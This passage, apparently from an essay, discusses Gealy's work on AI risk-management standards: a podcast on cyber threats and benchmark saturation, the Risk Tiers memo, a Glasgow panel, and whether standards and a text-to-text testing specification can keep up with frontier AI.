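Gealy discussed this work on 20 May 2026 in a 39-minute episode of *AI Standards Stack*. Its hosts are Michael Mainelli, who chairs Z/Yen, and Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, which promotes the use of standards and certification for AI. The published account is the hosts' own summary, which lists topics but gives few of Gealy's arguments, so it is not a source for quotations from him.

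According to the summary, he talked about how frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos could amplify cyber threats. He also discussed benchmark saturation, which happens when models score so well that a test can no longer tell them apart. This is a serious problem for SaferAI's method, because once every new model gets full marks on Cybench, the score no longer shows how much more dangerous the next model is. Researchers can write harder tests, and Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* presents saturation as less alarming than it seems, partly because AI can help write new tests faster. But the experts then have to estimate again what each new score means for real attacks.

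The hosts also mention a discussion of balancing innovation with safety, but do not report where Gealy thinks the balance lies. The *Risk Tiers* memo, which he co-wrote with 14 other people, is the nearest substitute. It says that different approaches to risk management have encouraged useful experiments but made it hard to compare companies or to see the total risk that society is accepting. It therefore favours more standardisation, with room for new methods. This point is narrower than the question of whether safety rules slow down AI itself.

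Two months before the podcast, on 17 March, he joined a panel on AI risk management in Glasgow. The AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* (2026) lists him with Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, Sue Daley of the trade association techUK, Vasileios Rovilos of the software company Credo AI, and Arcangelo Leone De Castris of the Alan Turing Institute. The session covered new standards, practical experience with them and the difficulties organisations face. The agenda does not give any panellist's views, though the organisers released recordings of the summit.

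### Whether standards can keep up

The most obvious objection to this work is that standards are too slow for frontier AI. ISO still lists the testing specification at an early stage, more than a year after the project began. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, calls for a faster route from research to standards. The 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues, which Gealy co-authored, supports part of this objection, saying that even most AI-specific risk standards were meant for narrower systems.

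The podcast summary mentions the challenges of addressing frontier risks, but Gealy has no direct reply to the objection on record. The *Risk Tiers* memo partly answers it. It accepts that the science is too immature for the best approach to be clear, but argues for starting risk management anyway, because even an imperfect version could prevent serious harm and the attempt shows where more research is needed.

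Another answer lies in the design of the testing specification, which would set rules for choosing prompts, checking the graders and reporting uncertainty, but leave the test questions to documents that are easier to update. Those rules could apply to models that do not exist yet. This division seems right to me, but it only works if somebody keeps the questions current.

The specification is also limited to systems that turn text into text, while many AI systems now browse websites, run software and send messages as well. An assessor could use it to check whether such a system gives dangerous advice, but would probably need a different kind of test to check whether the system does something dangerous on its own.
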